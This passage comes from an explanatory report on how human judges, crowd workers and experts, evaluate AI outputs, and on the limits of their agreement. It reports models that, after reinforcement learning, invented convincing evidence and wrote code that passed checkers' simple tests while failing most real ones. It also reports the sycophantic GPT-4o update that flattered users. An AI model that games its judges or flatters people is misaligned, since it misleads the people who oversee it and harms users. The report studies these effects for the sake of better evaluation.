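| Best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| Human paraphrase of a translation | 5.04 | 4.32 |
| Best machine | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Weakest machine | 4.85 | 3.32 |
| **Chinese to English** | | |
| First human translation | 5.09 | 4.34 |
| Second human translation | 5.03 | 4.29 |
| Professionals' favourite machine | 5.04 | 4.03 |
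| Crowd's favourite machine | 5.11 | 3.98 |
| Weakest machine | 4.83 | 3.89 |

The professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. For Chinese, the crowd workers ranked a machine translation first and one of the human translations seventh. For German, they ranked the human paraphrase below two machine translations. The linguists who wrote the paraphrase had deliberately moved away from the obvious wording, and Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easy to rate.

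The two groups did agree about the weakest systems, placing the same four at the bottom for German and the same two for Chinese, in the same order. The crowd could recognise the worst translations but had trouble telling the better ones apart, as the claim predicts. The crowd's scores for Chinese all lay within 0.28 points of each other, so chance probably affected the order near the top.

A separate group of professionals marked every error instead of giving a score, with a major error usually counting five times as much as a minor one. Their ranking of the systems mostly agreed with the ranking from professionals who only gave scores. The choice of judges therefore seems to have mattered more than the method, at least for ranking whole systems. On individual segments, the two groups agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of about 0.5.

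### Confidence as a stand-in for accuracy

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), the study of imitation models that Vila Suero cited, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. About 70 Mechanical Turk workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, although the training had not improved the models' factual knowledge.

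In one example, the imitation model was asked about two reinforcement learning methods. It copied ChatGPT's layout, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but got the substance completely wrong. Workers without the relevant knowledge could judge such an answer by little except its layout. Gudibande and colleagues also had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, compare the answers, and its ratings followed the same trends, so the style also influenced a judge with far broader knowledge than a typical crowd worker.

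Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told several models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and asked crowd workers on Prolific to mark factual and other errors. The researchers then checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowd workers missed some of the factual errors overall, and they missed more when the answer was assertive and fewer when it was cautious. They thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

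Inattention doesn't explain this well. In the first part of the study, Hosking and colleagues inserted answers to the wrong question, and workers rated them below the other answer in the pair over 97% of the time. When workers gave an overall score, a refusal to answer lowered the score far more than a factual error did. Assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, though good answers may simply sound more assertive.

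In *Style Over Substance* (2025), Wu and Aji found a similar ordering when they had crowd workers, expert annotators and language models judge deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. They then asked for separate ratings of qualities such as accuracy and language. This markedly improved the language models' judgements but did not significantly improve the crowd's, since rating accuracy separately does little to help people who can't tell whether a statement is true.

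### Long texts, small errors and a model trained to persuade

To test what happens when training exploits the limits of its judges, Wen and colleagues had people check answers that small language models gave before and after reinforcement learning. In a reading task, 35 people from Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, were given a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model's argument for one of two answers to a question. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In a programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests.

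The researchers trained the reading model once with a reward model built to predict people's verdicts on such arguments and once with a general reward model built from public votes on chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available, because people in a pilot had mostly written two or three simple tests.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved, before and after | All judgements that were wrong, before and after |
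|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | 41% → 65% | 43% → 59% |
| Reading, general reward model | 47% → 70% | 41% → 48% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 30% → 48% | 31% → 46% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models' correctness barely changed. The student programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so lower effort does not explain their higher approval. The reading model had learned to invent convincing evidence and to stop contradicting itself. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but tended to pass the students' tests. In one case, its program passed every test the student wrote but only 27% of the full set, while the earlier model's faulty program passed 58% of the full set. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their errors fooled people far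 less often.

In the reading task, lack of time seems to have limited the judges more than lack of expertise, although these results are often read as an argument for experts. An ordinary reader needs about 15 minutes to read a 5,000-token passage. The trusted answers came from three to five people with no time limit, so careful general readers could answer the questions. A literature professor with three minutes might have done little better than the teachers from Upwork. In the programming task, the judges had relevant skills, and their false approvals still rose by 18 points. Wen and colleagues did not compare stronger and weaker judges, so the size of any protection from greater skill is unknown.

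Experts reading about their own work also miss some small errors. For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) recruited ten researchers with 10 to 45 years of experience through NASA's Langley Research Center. Each chose three papers they had written and asked twelve questions about them. A system built on Mixtral, an older open model, looked up passages and answered. The researchers first commented freely on the answers, then reviewed them again with a checklist of known errors.

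All ten scientists noticed without prompting that the system had misinterpreted a paper. Only one noticed invented or garbled citation details, and only because the system had got that scientist's own name wrong. With the checklist, eight found errors of this kind, though some of the improvement may have come from reading the answers a second time. Still, a person doesn't need expertise in aeronautics to see that a reference to page 13 of a ten-page article is wrong. The scientists overlooked such errors because they were concentrating on the science.

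The scientists' knowledge was essential for catching other errors. One answer, about testing a large array of microphones, left out the main test. The model developer on the team noted only that the answer lacked detail, while the scientist saw that it also got the sequence of tests wrong. Another question concerned "BVI noise", the sound of a helicopter blade cutting through the swirling air left by another blade. The system interpreted the term as referring to a "boundary value problem" and gave a consistent explanation of the wrong topic. Several of the ten scientists worried that plausible mistakes would mislead people outside the field.

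For the contract assistant, this suggests giving the lawyer a short checklist with the draft, or having someone else check dates and clause numbers first. She would then spend her time on errors that only a lawyer can see.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered the gap between approval and quality in ChatGPT, which some 500 million people used each week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o the next day.

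The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. This and other changes had each looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good. So did its A/B tests, in which a small group of users tried the new version while others kept the old one. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, said that the model "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI's release checks did not include an evaluation for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model anyway, giving more weight to favourable results from many users than to a vague warning from a few testers. It later called this the wrong decision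 and said that it would block future releases because of such warnings, even when A/B tests looked good.

The episode gives only partial support to the case for domain experts. The testers were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's written principles for how its models should behave. Sensing the problem required a clear idea of what the product should be like and enough time with the model to notice a pattern, but not expertise in medicine or law. A single flattering answer may look harmless and please the user, and a thumbs-up given at the time can't record harm that appears a month later. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

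### What voters reward in public arenas

Public voting sites show similar preferences on a larger scale. The best known is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, which developers also use for reward models. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) added terms to this formula for the length of each answer and its use of headings, bold text and lists, so that part of a win can be attributed to style instead of to the language model.

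The measure of length was the difference in tokens between two answers divided by their combined length. A 520-token answer therefore leads a 500-token answer by only 0.02, while a 40-token answer leads a 20-token answer by 0.33. Length mattered much more than formatting. After the correction, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially.

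College-educated users still seem to prefer longer answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar ranking from the data vendor's chat platform, where 89% of users had a college degree. An answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival, and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they saw the delay as a sign of thought.

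Tone matters as well. In April 2025, Arena found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. When Arena corrected for tone, emojis and formatting, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's operators as saying that Meta should have made clear that this version of Maverick was a customised model "to optimize for human preference".

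The voters may still have been right, since longer answers may contain more useful information and an encouraging tone may be part of a good answer. Li and colleagues warn that their correction can't separate length from quality when the two are correlated. But the features that won votes are ones a developer can add without making answers more accurate.

Arena has also begun to rank models separately on the hardest prompts from expert users. Arena's *Studying the Frontier* compares this ranking with the general one, using data from December 2025 and correcting for style. On general prompts, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1460 and xAI's Grok 4.1 scored 1465. On expert prompts, they scored 1545 and 1440. On the usual scale, a lead of 105 points means winning about 65% of direct comparisons, so two models that were nearly tied on general prompts were far apart on expert ones. In *What Do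 Models Still Suck At?*, a talk that drew on Arena's data, Gostev (2026) counted satisfying expert users among the gaps that remained as models improved.

However, Arena's comparison changes both the prompts and the voters, so Claude may have been better at hard tasks in a way that anyone could have seen. Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, come closer to isolating the effect of the voters. They analysed about 108,000 comparisons on Scale AI's platform and tested whether knowing a user's profession helped predict which model they would prefer. If profession made no difference, the test statistic should have been around 209. It was 393, and still 305 after they allowed for the topic of the prompt. On coding tasks, software engineers favoured Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models more than other users did.

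Even within a topic, professionals ask different questions from other users. A doctor might ask about care after an operation, while other users ask about tiredness or exercise. Gu and colleagues classed 61% of medical professionals' prompts about medicine and 51% of legal professionals' prompts about law as highly difficult. The analysis did not control for difficulty and had no answer key, so it shows that professionals have different preferences but not that they judge more accurately. Scale AI also has a commercial interest in the result because it supplies experts to model developers.

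### Is it expertise, or time, training and pay?

Many studies compare specialists with people hired for quick tasks. Specialists usually earn more, take longer, get better instructions and care more about the result, and any of these could produce a gap between the groups even if they knew the subject equally well.

| Comparison | What the two sides shared | What differed besides subject knowledge |
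|---|---|---|
| GPQA's experts and outsiders | The questions | Probably little, as the outsiders were highly skilled and had ample time |
| Professionals and crowd workers in Freitag and colleagues | Translations, context and rating scale | Pay, selection, practice, and three ratings per segment instead of one |
| Researchers and crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues | Answers and list of errors | Care, and a stake in the result |
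| Engineers and other users in Gu and colleagues | Platform and broad topic | The prompts each group wrote |

The researchers in the third comparison had no special knowledge of the subjects but checked carefully, so the gap between them and the crowd is stronger evidence that care and time matter than that expertise does. Hosking and colleagues suggest that a selected pool of trained and motivated annotators might reduce the problem.

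Higher pay alone is unlikely to stop judges from being misled. In the reading task, Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one, and allowed three minutes for each, so someone who was always right could have earned about $60 an hour. In the programming task, a confident and correct judgement earned $9. The judges had good reason to try hard, but the trained models still misled them. Gudibande and colleagues paid their crowd workers about $15 an hour, which was also not especially low for such work.

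The effect of professional training is easier to isolate in translation, because some people know both languages but have never studied how to translate. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) re-examined a claim that machines had matched human translators from Chinese to English. The original judges were bilingual crowd workers, while the new study compared professional translators with bilingual people who had no translation qualification. Freitag and colleagues cite it as showing that professionals could tell human translations from machine ones where crowd workers could not. The 2018 paper also describes an earlier project, covering 11 languages, in which crowd workers gave machine translations higher scores than professionals did and corrected very little, apparently because knowing the languages was not enough to notice the subtler faults.

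None of these experiments varies expertise, time and training separately across easy and hard outputs. An experiment that did would pay specialists and lay people the same and give half of each group a short time limit and the other half no limit. Half the people in each condition would also get a checklist. Everyone would judge the same outputs, ranging from easy to hard, with trusted answers for each. If subject knowledge itself becomes more important, the specialists' lead should grow with difficulty even among people who have a checklist and plenty of time. GPQA suggests that it would on questions that take years of study to answer. On long passages of ordinary English, much of the lead would probably disappear once lay readers had time to finish.

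## How far can experts themselves be trusted?

Two qualified lawyers can read the same draft about the cleaning contract and disagree on whether the company should send it. A data team that trains or tests an assistant on one lawyer's labels assumes other lawyers would mostly give the same labels, and that she would give them again in three months. It also assumes she can find faults in the model's answers, which may be better than her own. Recent studies cast some doubt on all three assumptions.

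### How often experts agree

In May 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of how well language models answer medical questions. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 grading criteria, and 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped build it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. OpenAI also asked physicians to judge whether answers met specific criteria, such as those on emergency referral and asking for missing information. They agreed with one another 55% to 75% of the time.

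Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalysed 60,896 of these judgements in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. Each case is one answer judged on one criterion, usually by two physicians, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so much of their agreement could be due to chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.36.

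Most of the variation in labels (81.8%) came from how a particular physician read a particular answer on a particular criterion. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8% and differences between physicians for 2.4%, so a few unusually harsh or lenient physicians did not cause the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points.

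Missing information made a clearer difference. Physicians split on 28% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or left out something they needed to know. They split on 13.4% of cases where the medicine was uncertain, and on 13.2% of cases where nothing was uncertain. So physicians could usually agree on how to handle a real medical unknown, but disagreed more often when they had to guess at the patient's situation. Two lawyers might similarly disagree about the cleaning contract if one assumes that the manager already sent a notice in December. Showing both the correspondence would settle it. But the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so better case files would not remove most of the disagreement.

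Professionals in other fields agree about as often. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, an OpenAI study from September 2025, collected tasks from 44 occupations, such as legal work, nursing and finance. Experts in each occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's without being told which was which, and took over an hour per comparison on average. A grader's choice counts as 1 for the model, 0 for the human and 0.5 for a tie. If two graders give $H_1$ and $H_2$, their agreement is

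$$A = 1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

averaged over all pairs of graders. A tie against a win therefore earns half credit. The average was 71%. Graders who chose at random would score 50% if they never declared a tie, and 56% if they used all three options equally often.

Experts agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's, so they may agree less as models improve. When other experts reviewed a set of comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they judged GPT-5's work to be better in 23% of their ratings.

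Agreement can be lower still when nobody can look up the answer. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored short research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Before any discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time on which of two proposals was better, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

The agreement figure usually quoted from this study, 77%, covers only 92 selected pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher had reported strong confidence after a discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The figure is also an estimate, because many of the pairs combined proposals that different people had scored. Baig and colleagues therefore drew one score for each proposal from researchers outside the original discussion and checked which was higher. On the 50 pairs where a single outside researcher had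 scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal. This is correct, since they had 90 minutes of solo work and 60 minutes of discussion for every 15 proposals. They might have agreed more often with more time.

### What a ceiling on agreement means

Suppose each question has a right answer, and two experts err independently and are each right with probability $q$. The earlier formula for how often two judges agree then becomes $a = q^2 + (1-q)^2$, and solving for $q$ gives

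$$q = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

A perfect system would match one expert's labels only when that expert was right, so its score would also be $q$.

| Two experts agree | Each expert is right, and a perfect system scores | A majority of three is right |
|---|---|---|
| 53% (safety proposals, before discussion) | 62% | 68% |
| 71% (GDPval) | 82% | 92% |
| 77% (selected safety proposals) | 87% | 95% |

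If experts agree 71% of the time, a system as good as an expert scores 71% against one expert's labels. A perfect system scores 82%, because the expert is right only 82% of the time. A system that scored 78% would be right about 93% of the time, much more often than the expert. A score of 90% should make a data team suspicious, because the system could reach it only by reproducing some of the expert's mistakes.

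The table's figures are too optimistic if experts make the same errors, as crowd workers often do. The figures also don't apply to questions of taste, which have no true answer for extra votes to uncover. If 60% of lawyers would call a draft too cautious, the label records what most lawyers think, and even a system that always predicts the majority view will match a randomly chosen lawyer only 60% of the time.

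### Standards that experts cannot fully state

A data team might hope to avoid disagreement by choosing one good expert and teaching the model that person's standards. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* with nine experts, three from language technology research and six from the IT industry, with an average of 6.4 years of experience. The experts scored business proposals generated from patents on six qualities, such as technical validity, market size and innovativeness. They later filled in a questionnaire about their background, their criteria for each score and their reasoning on several examples.

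The researchers then tried to make a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, match each expert's scores. They used prompts, fine-tuning, and model editing, which changes selected parts of a model directly. For editing, they used a few examples and what the expert had written in the questionnaire.

| What the model was given | Scores matched exactly, averaged over the nine experts |
|---|---|
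| The proposal and a description of the quality | 16% |
| The same, plus a few proposals the expert had scored | 27% |
| Fine-tuning on the expert's scores | 33% |
| Editing, with the expert's background | 29% |
| Editing, with background and stated criteria | 26% |
| Editing, with background, criteria and reasoning | 24% |

Examples in the prompt helped for all nine experts. Adding the experts' stated criteria to the editing made the match worse for seven of them, and so did adding the criteria and the reasoning together. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they cannot put into words. They also note that the experts described their criteria after scoring, so some descriptions may be rationalisations.

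The weakness could equally lie in the model, since a stronger one might make better use of written criteria. The study tested one small model and one editing method. The safer conclusion is that a data team should collect an expert's scored examples along with her rules, and check whether applying the rules reproduces the scores.

The experts differed greatly. Without any information about the expert, the model matched 34% of one person's scores and 2% of another's. During editing, it matched about 36% of scores for technical validity but only 4% for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues attribute this gap to how well a reader can judge each quality from the proposal alone. Market size doesn't fit this explanation well. Judging it usually takes outside knowledge, yet the model matched 34% of those scores.

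About three months later, the experts scored some proposals again. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same; 37.5% rose and 25% fell, all by one point. All three shares are multiples of one eighth, so the sample may have been very small. Still, Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study that found similar instability in pathologists, who repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time when they looked again at biopsies with borderline abnormal cells. A company can measure this cheaply by slipping a few old drafts into the lawyer's queue each quarter. No score in the business study moved by more than one point, so a lawyer's scores might drift while her judgments of clearly good and clearly bad drafts stayed the same.

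### When the model writes the better answer

HealthBench also compared models with physicians. OpenAI had some physicians write answers unaided and others improve answers that models had written. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, the unaided answers scored lowest. Physicians could improve answers from September 2024 models, but not those from OpenAI's newest models in April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3. OpenAI acknowledged that physicians do not normally write chat-style answers, so the test may have favored the models.

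In April 2026, OpenAI gave physicians a harder test under better conditions. *HealthBench Professional* (Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) uses 525 tasks chosen from 15,079 candidates that physicians had created in conversations with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot for medical work. A physician from the relevant specialty did each task, with unlimited time and web access but no AI. The physicians scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

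The size of the lead depended on the work, according to a review by a physician, OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026).

| Type of task | Physicians | GPT-5.4 alone | ChatGPT for Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on a patient's care | 42.7 | about 51 | 51.0 |
| Writing and documentation | 32.1 | 34.6 | 64.1 |
| Medical research | 56.3 | 58.1 | 67.0 |

GPT-5.4 alone was barely ahead of the physicians on writing and documentation, so most of ChatGPT for Clinicians' lead there came from something other than the model's medical knowledge. Physicians wrote the grading criteria after talking to ChatGPT for Clinicians, so the criteria may have favoured its way of laying out a document. GPT-5.4 also did the grading. However, OpenAI deliberately included more of the tasks on which its own models did poorly, which favoured the physicians. The physicians and ChatGPT for Clinicians were statistically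 tied on difficult tasks that came from ordinary use rather than from deliberate attempts to make the model fail.

Models have improved since. In *InclusionMed* (November 2026), the InclusionMed Collaboration ran 22 models on the same 525 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored above 60 in each of five kinds of clinical work, from diagnosis to follow-up. The collaboration left out the original HealthBench because scores on it no longer separated models well.

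Writing good answers is only part of a physician's job, though. The collaboration also had models carry out 100 tasks in simulated patient records. A single failed step meant failing the whole task. The best of the ten leading models, Claude Fable 5.1, completed 62%. No physicians took this test, so it doesn't show how models compare with them.

### Can experts still find the errors?

A physician who can't improve an answer may still be able to see what is wrong with it. Editing experiments do not measure this ability well, because an edit can fix an error but make the rest of the answer worse. Suppose a physician corrects a dangerous dose, which gains 8 points under the grading criteria, but also shortens the answer and removes three useful details worth 3 points each. The score falls by one point even though she caught the worst error.

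Other evidence suggests that physicians can still find faults in answers that score higher than their own. About a third of the tasks in HealthBench Professional came from physicians who were trying to make a model fail, and ChatGPT for Clinicians fell well short of full marks on criteria that physicians wrote. At least three physicians checked each set of criteria, and a group reviewing an answer can list requirements that one physician overlooks while answering the question.

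In a later study, described in OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a panel of physicians compared models' answers with answers written by other physicians. The panel reviewed 3,500 responses. It rated those of GPT-5.5 Instant, a model available to free users, above the physicians' and found fewer failures in them, such as missed warning signs. OpenAI still has physicians look for failures, and says they have reviewed more than 700,000 responses.

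None of these studies shows how many errors the physicians missed. To find out, researchers would need to plant known errors in good answers and record both how many the experts caught and how many sound answers they wrongly flagged. False alarms matter more as models improve. If a share $e$ of answers contains an error, and an expert flags a share $h$ of the faulty answers and a share $f$ of the sound ones, the probability that a flagged answer really contains an error is

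$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{eh}{eh + (1-e)f}$$

Suppose an expert catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound answers. If 20% of answers contain an error, 80% of her flags are correct. If only 2% do, about 25% of her flags are correct, even though her skill is the same. A team that accepted all her corrections would then damage about three good answers for each bad one it repaired.

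Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, physicians tested it in 6,924 conversations and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, according to The Decoder. If the physicians caught only half of the real errors and raised no false alarms, the true failure rate would be about 0.8% rather than 0.4%, and nobody could tell from the ratings alone.

Experts are likely to keep this ability longest on questions where they can check the answer against an outside source. The company lawyer may write a clumsier reply than the assistant, but she can open the contract and count back ninety days from 1 April. She has much less to check against when the assistant advises on whether a supplier would accept a later notice in return for a longer contract. On questions like that, she may also drop a sound objection if the model is more persuasive than she is.

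### Choosing an expert

Most organisations start by checking credentials. Patwardhan and colleagues required at least four years in the occupation, a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. They accepted fewer than 10% of applicants to write the tasks, and their experts had 14 years of experience on average. Such checks remove people who don't know the work, but the experts who pass can still disagree, as the 71% agreement rate shows.

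A better guide is the candidate's performance on a gold set, a group of examples with trusted labels that a team keeps out of training. The set needs to be fairly large, because a candidate who labels 43 of 50 drafts correctly scores 86% with a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. It also needs varied drafts, because skill in professional judgement is surprisingly specific to the case. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of 6,342 medical students in which about 80% of the error variation came from the individual question. Doing well on five cleaning contracts is therefore weak evidence that a candidate can judge a software licence. When a strong candidate disagrees with the gold label, someone should ask for her reasons before marking her wrong, since the label may be the mistake.

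Current practice matters where the facts or the rules change. In *TASTE*, 9% of the disagreements arose because one researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work. To guard against this, *TasteVal* (2026), a test that compares AI systems with human experts at planning AI experiments, recruited 24 people who had directly relevant research experience and had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. It also paid each of them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field and writing a short review before starting. A company could do the same on a smaller scale by paying an outside lawyer to spend an afternoon reading its standard contracts.

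The evidence is less clear on how narrow an expert's field should be. Baig and colleagues recommend giving researchers proposals from their own narrower areas, because 23% of the disagreements came from different beliefs about, for example, how well a technique would work. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians agreed more when judging cases in their own specialty. But they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had judged, so they could easily have missed a real effect. Narrow matching also seems more useful for finding errors than for raising agreement, since two lawyers from outside a field may both approve a draft that breaks a rule neither of them knows.

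### How adjudication works

A gold set is only as accurate as its labels, and one expert's labels are right perhaps 80% to 90% of the time under the assumptions in the table above. In adjudication, several experts review an item and settle their differences before anyone treats the label as true. Soskin Hicks and colleagues used at least three physicians for each task in HealthBench Professional. According to OpenMFM, one physician wrote the conversation and the grading criteria and rated the model's response from 1 to 7. Another independently reviewed whether the case was realistic and hard enough and whether the criteria were sound. A final adjudicator resolved remaining uncertainties and confirmed the medical content.

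Adjudication can correct misunderstandings that a vote can at best outweigh. Baig and colleagues had researchers score proposals alone, discuss their differences in pairs, and then revise their scores. They identified the causes of disagreement from transcripts of the discussions. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 6% both found the text confusing. A short conversation can clear up errors like these completely. Another 21% came from giving different weight to importance, tractability and novelty, and talking may not resolve that at all.

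Discussion did not increase the researchers' agreement overall. Their agreement with researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion went from 53% to 49% across all labels, but rose from 59% to 68% for labels they gave with strong confidence. Averaging the two partners' earlier scores gave 57%, so exchanging reasons seems to have helped. However, the 68% is based on only 65 comparisons. If the pattern is real, discussion mainly helped researchers recognise which of their judgements were sound, so a team that used discussion without confidence ratings would lose most of the benefit.

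For the contract assistant, two lawyers could label each draft separately, using the same documents, and discuss only the drafts they disagree on. Each would then privately record a new label and a confidence rating, so that the senior lawyer's opinion doesn't replace the junior's. A third lawyer would decide the remaining disputes and write down the reason, which can become a rule for later drafts. The team should also keep the original labels, because they show how often the lawyers agreed before talking. If the lawyers still disagree on a draft, the team should leave it out of the gold set or give it both labels, because it isn't fair to mark the assistant wrong on a question that the company's own lawyers answer differently.

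## When does a broad range of people matter more than expertise?

Experts' labels are most useful where knowledge of the subject settles the question, as it does for a notice deadline. If two lawyers disagree about the deadline, at least one of them is wrong. But if they disagree about whether the contract assistant's reply sounds cold, each may be right about how it sounds to them, and neither knows better than the office manager who has to read it. For questions like this, a team needs some other reason to trust one group of people over another.

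Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers mix up three roles that annotators play in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and that each role calls for different people, questions and checks.

### Extending, informing and deciding

In the first role, extension, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to look at. The designers can overrule the annotators freely, because the labels are only meant to match the designers' views.

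In the second role, annotators provide evidence. They may know a fact that the designers don't, such as whether a dose is safe, or they may reveal what a community thinks, such as whether people find a word offensive. Designers would be irrational to ignore good evidence because they disagreed with it.

In the third role, annotators have authority. Coyne compares them to a small legislature, whose decisions count because of whom it represents, not because they are correct. A random, representative group of annotators might have this authority, provided the developer has agreed to give it that power, but a lone annotator does not.

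| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy | Designers' own labels, or agreement between annotators | One label, usually the majority's |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Whether the answer is true, given what they know | Agreement between annotators | One label, usually the majority's |
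| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Whether most people would find the answer offensive | Not by agreement or designers' labels | The share of people giving each answer |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Whether the system should be able to give this answer | Not by agreement or designers' labels | Majority rule as a starting point, perhaps with more weight for minorities |

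Annotators can all make the same mistake, so labels confirmed against an outside reference are a better check on facts than agreement among annotators. When participants have the authority to decide the answer, a team can still check the procedure, for instance by recording who declined to take part and whether the participants understood the question.

Coyne finds that well-known projects mix these roles. OpenAI screened InstructGPT's labellers for agreement with its researchers, which fits the role of extension. Yet the instructions told labellers to make outputs helpful, truthful and harmless without saying by whose standard, so one labeller might apply OpenAI's policy and another her own conscience. Coyne suggests that this confusion partly explains the low agreement between annotators in this field. It is worse when a company advertises public input but removes annotators who disagree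 with it, because the company keeps control of the system while appearing to share the responsibility.

### One answer about the end of life

Suppose a hospital runs an assistant for patients' families. A woman writes that her father is dying and that his doctors want to stop his drip. She asks whether he will suffer from thirst and whether he could ask for help to die. The assistant's draft describes what usually happens when doctors stop giving fluids, offers comfort, and says that it cannot discuss assisted dying. A single preference comparison would combine three different judgements into one label. Coyne recommends separating them and collecting feedback on each in its own way.

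The hospital needs factual evidence to judge the medical statements. It should ask palliative care doctors and nurses whether each statement is correct, check their labels against clinical guidelines, and settle on one verdict for each. Asking a thousand relatives would add little to that evidence.

Coyne leaves tone mostly to the developer, which owns the product and has its reputation at stake, though annotators may know more about what customers like. Here the families' reactions seem more important than the hospital's house style. The hospital could ask recently bereaved people of different faiths, and of none, how they would have felt about the reply. It should also keep all the answers, not just the majority view. If 60% welcome a mention of prayer and 40% find it intrusive, a majority label would teach the assistant to mention prayer to everyone. With opinion this divided, the assistant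 should probably wait to see whether the daughter brings up religion herself.

Reasonable people persistently disagree about whether the assistant should discuss assisted dying at all, and no fact settles the question. Coyne thinks either authority or extension can be appropriate here. The hospital could convene a representative panel of local residents and commit in advance to following its decision, within the law. Or the hospital could decide for itself, which would at least make clear who is responsible. A panel could tell the assistant to refer such questions to staff, but it would have no authority over medical facts, such as whether a drug is safe.

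The boundaries are less clear than this division implies. Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, draw on philosophers of science who argue that values also enter into decisions about facts. How sure the assistant should be before it tells the daughter that her father will feel no thirst depends partly on how bad a mistake would be. Two doctors who agree on the evidence could still disagree about that. Coyne also leaves open how to weigh accuracy, tone and permission when they conflict, and says that someone in one of the same three roles has to decide.

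### How much do judgements of value vary?

Asking many kinds of people is useful only if they give different answers. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used Prolific to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants first rated how important various qualities were in a language model, on a scale from 0 to 100 with the numbers hidden. They then talked to some of 21 models, often about values or controversial subjects, and rated the models' responses.

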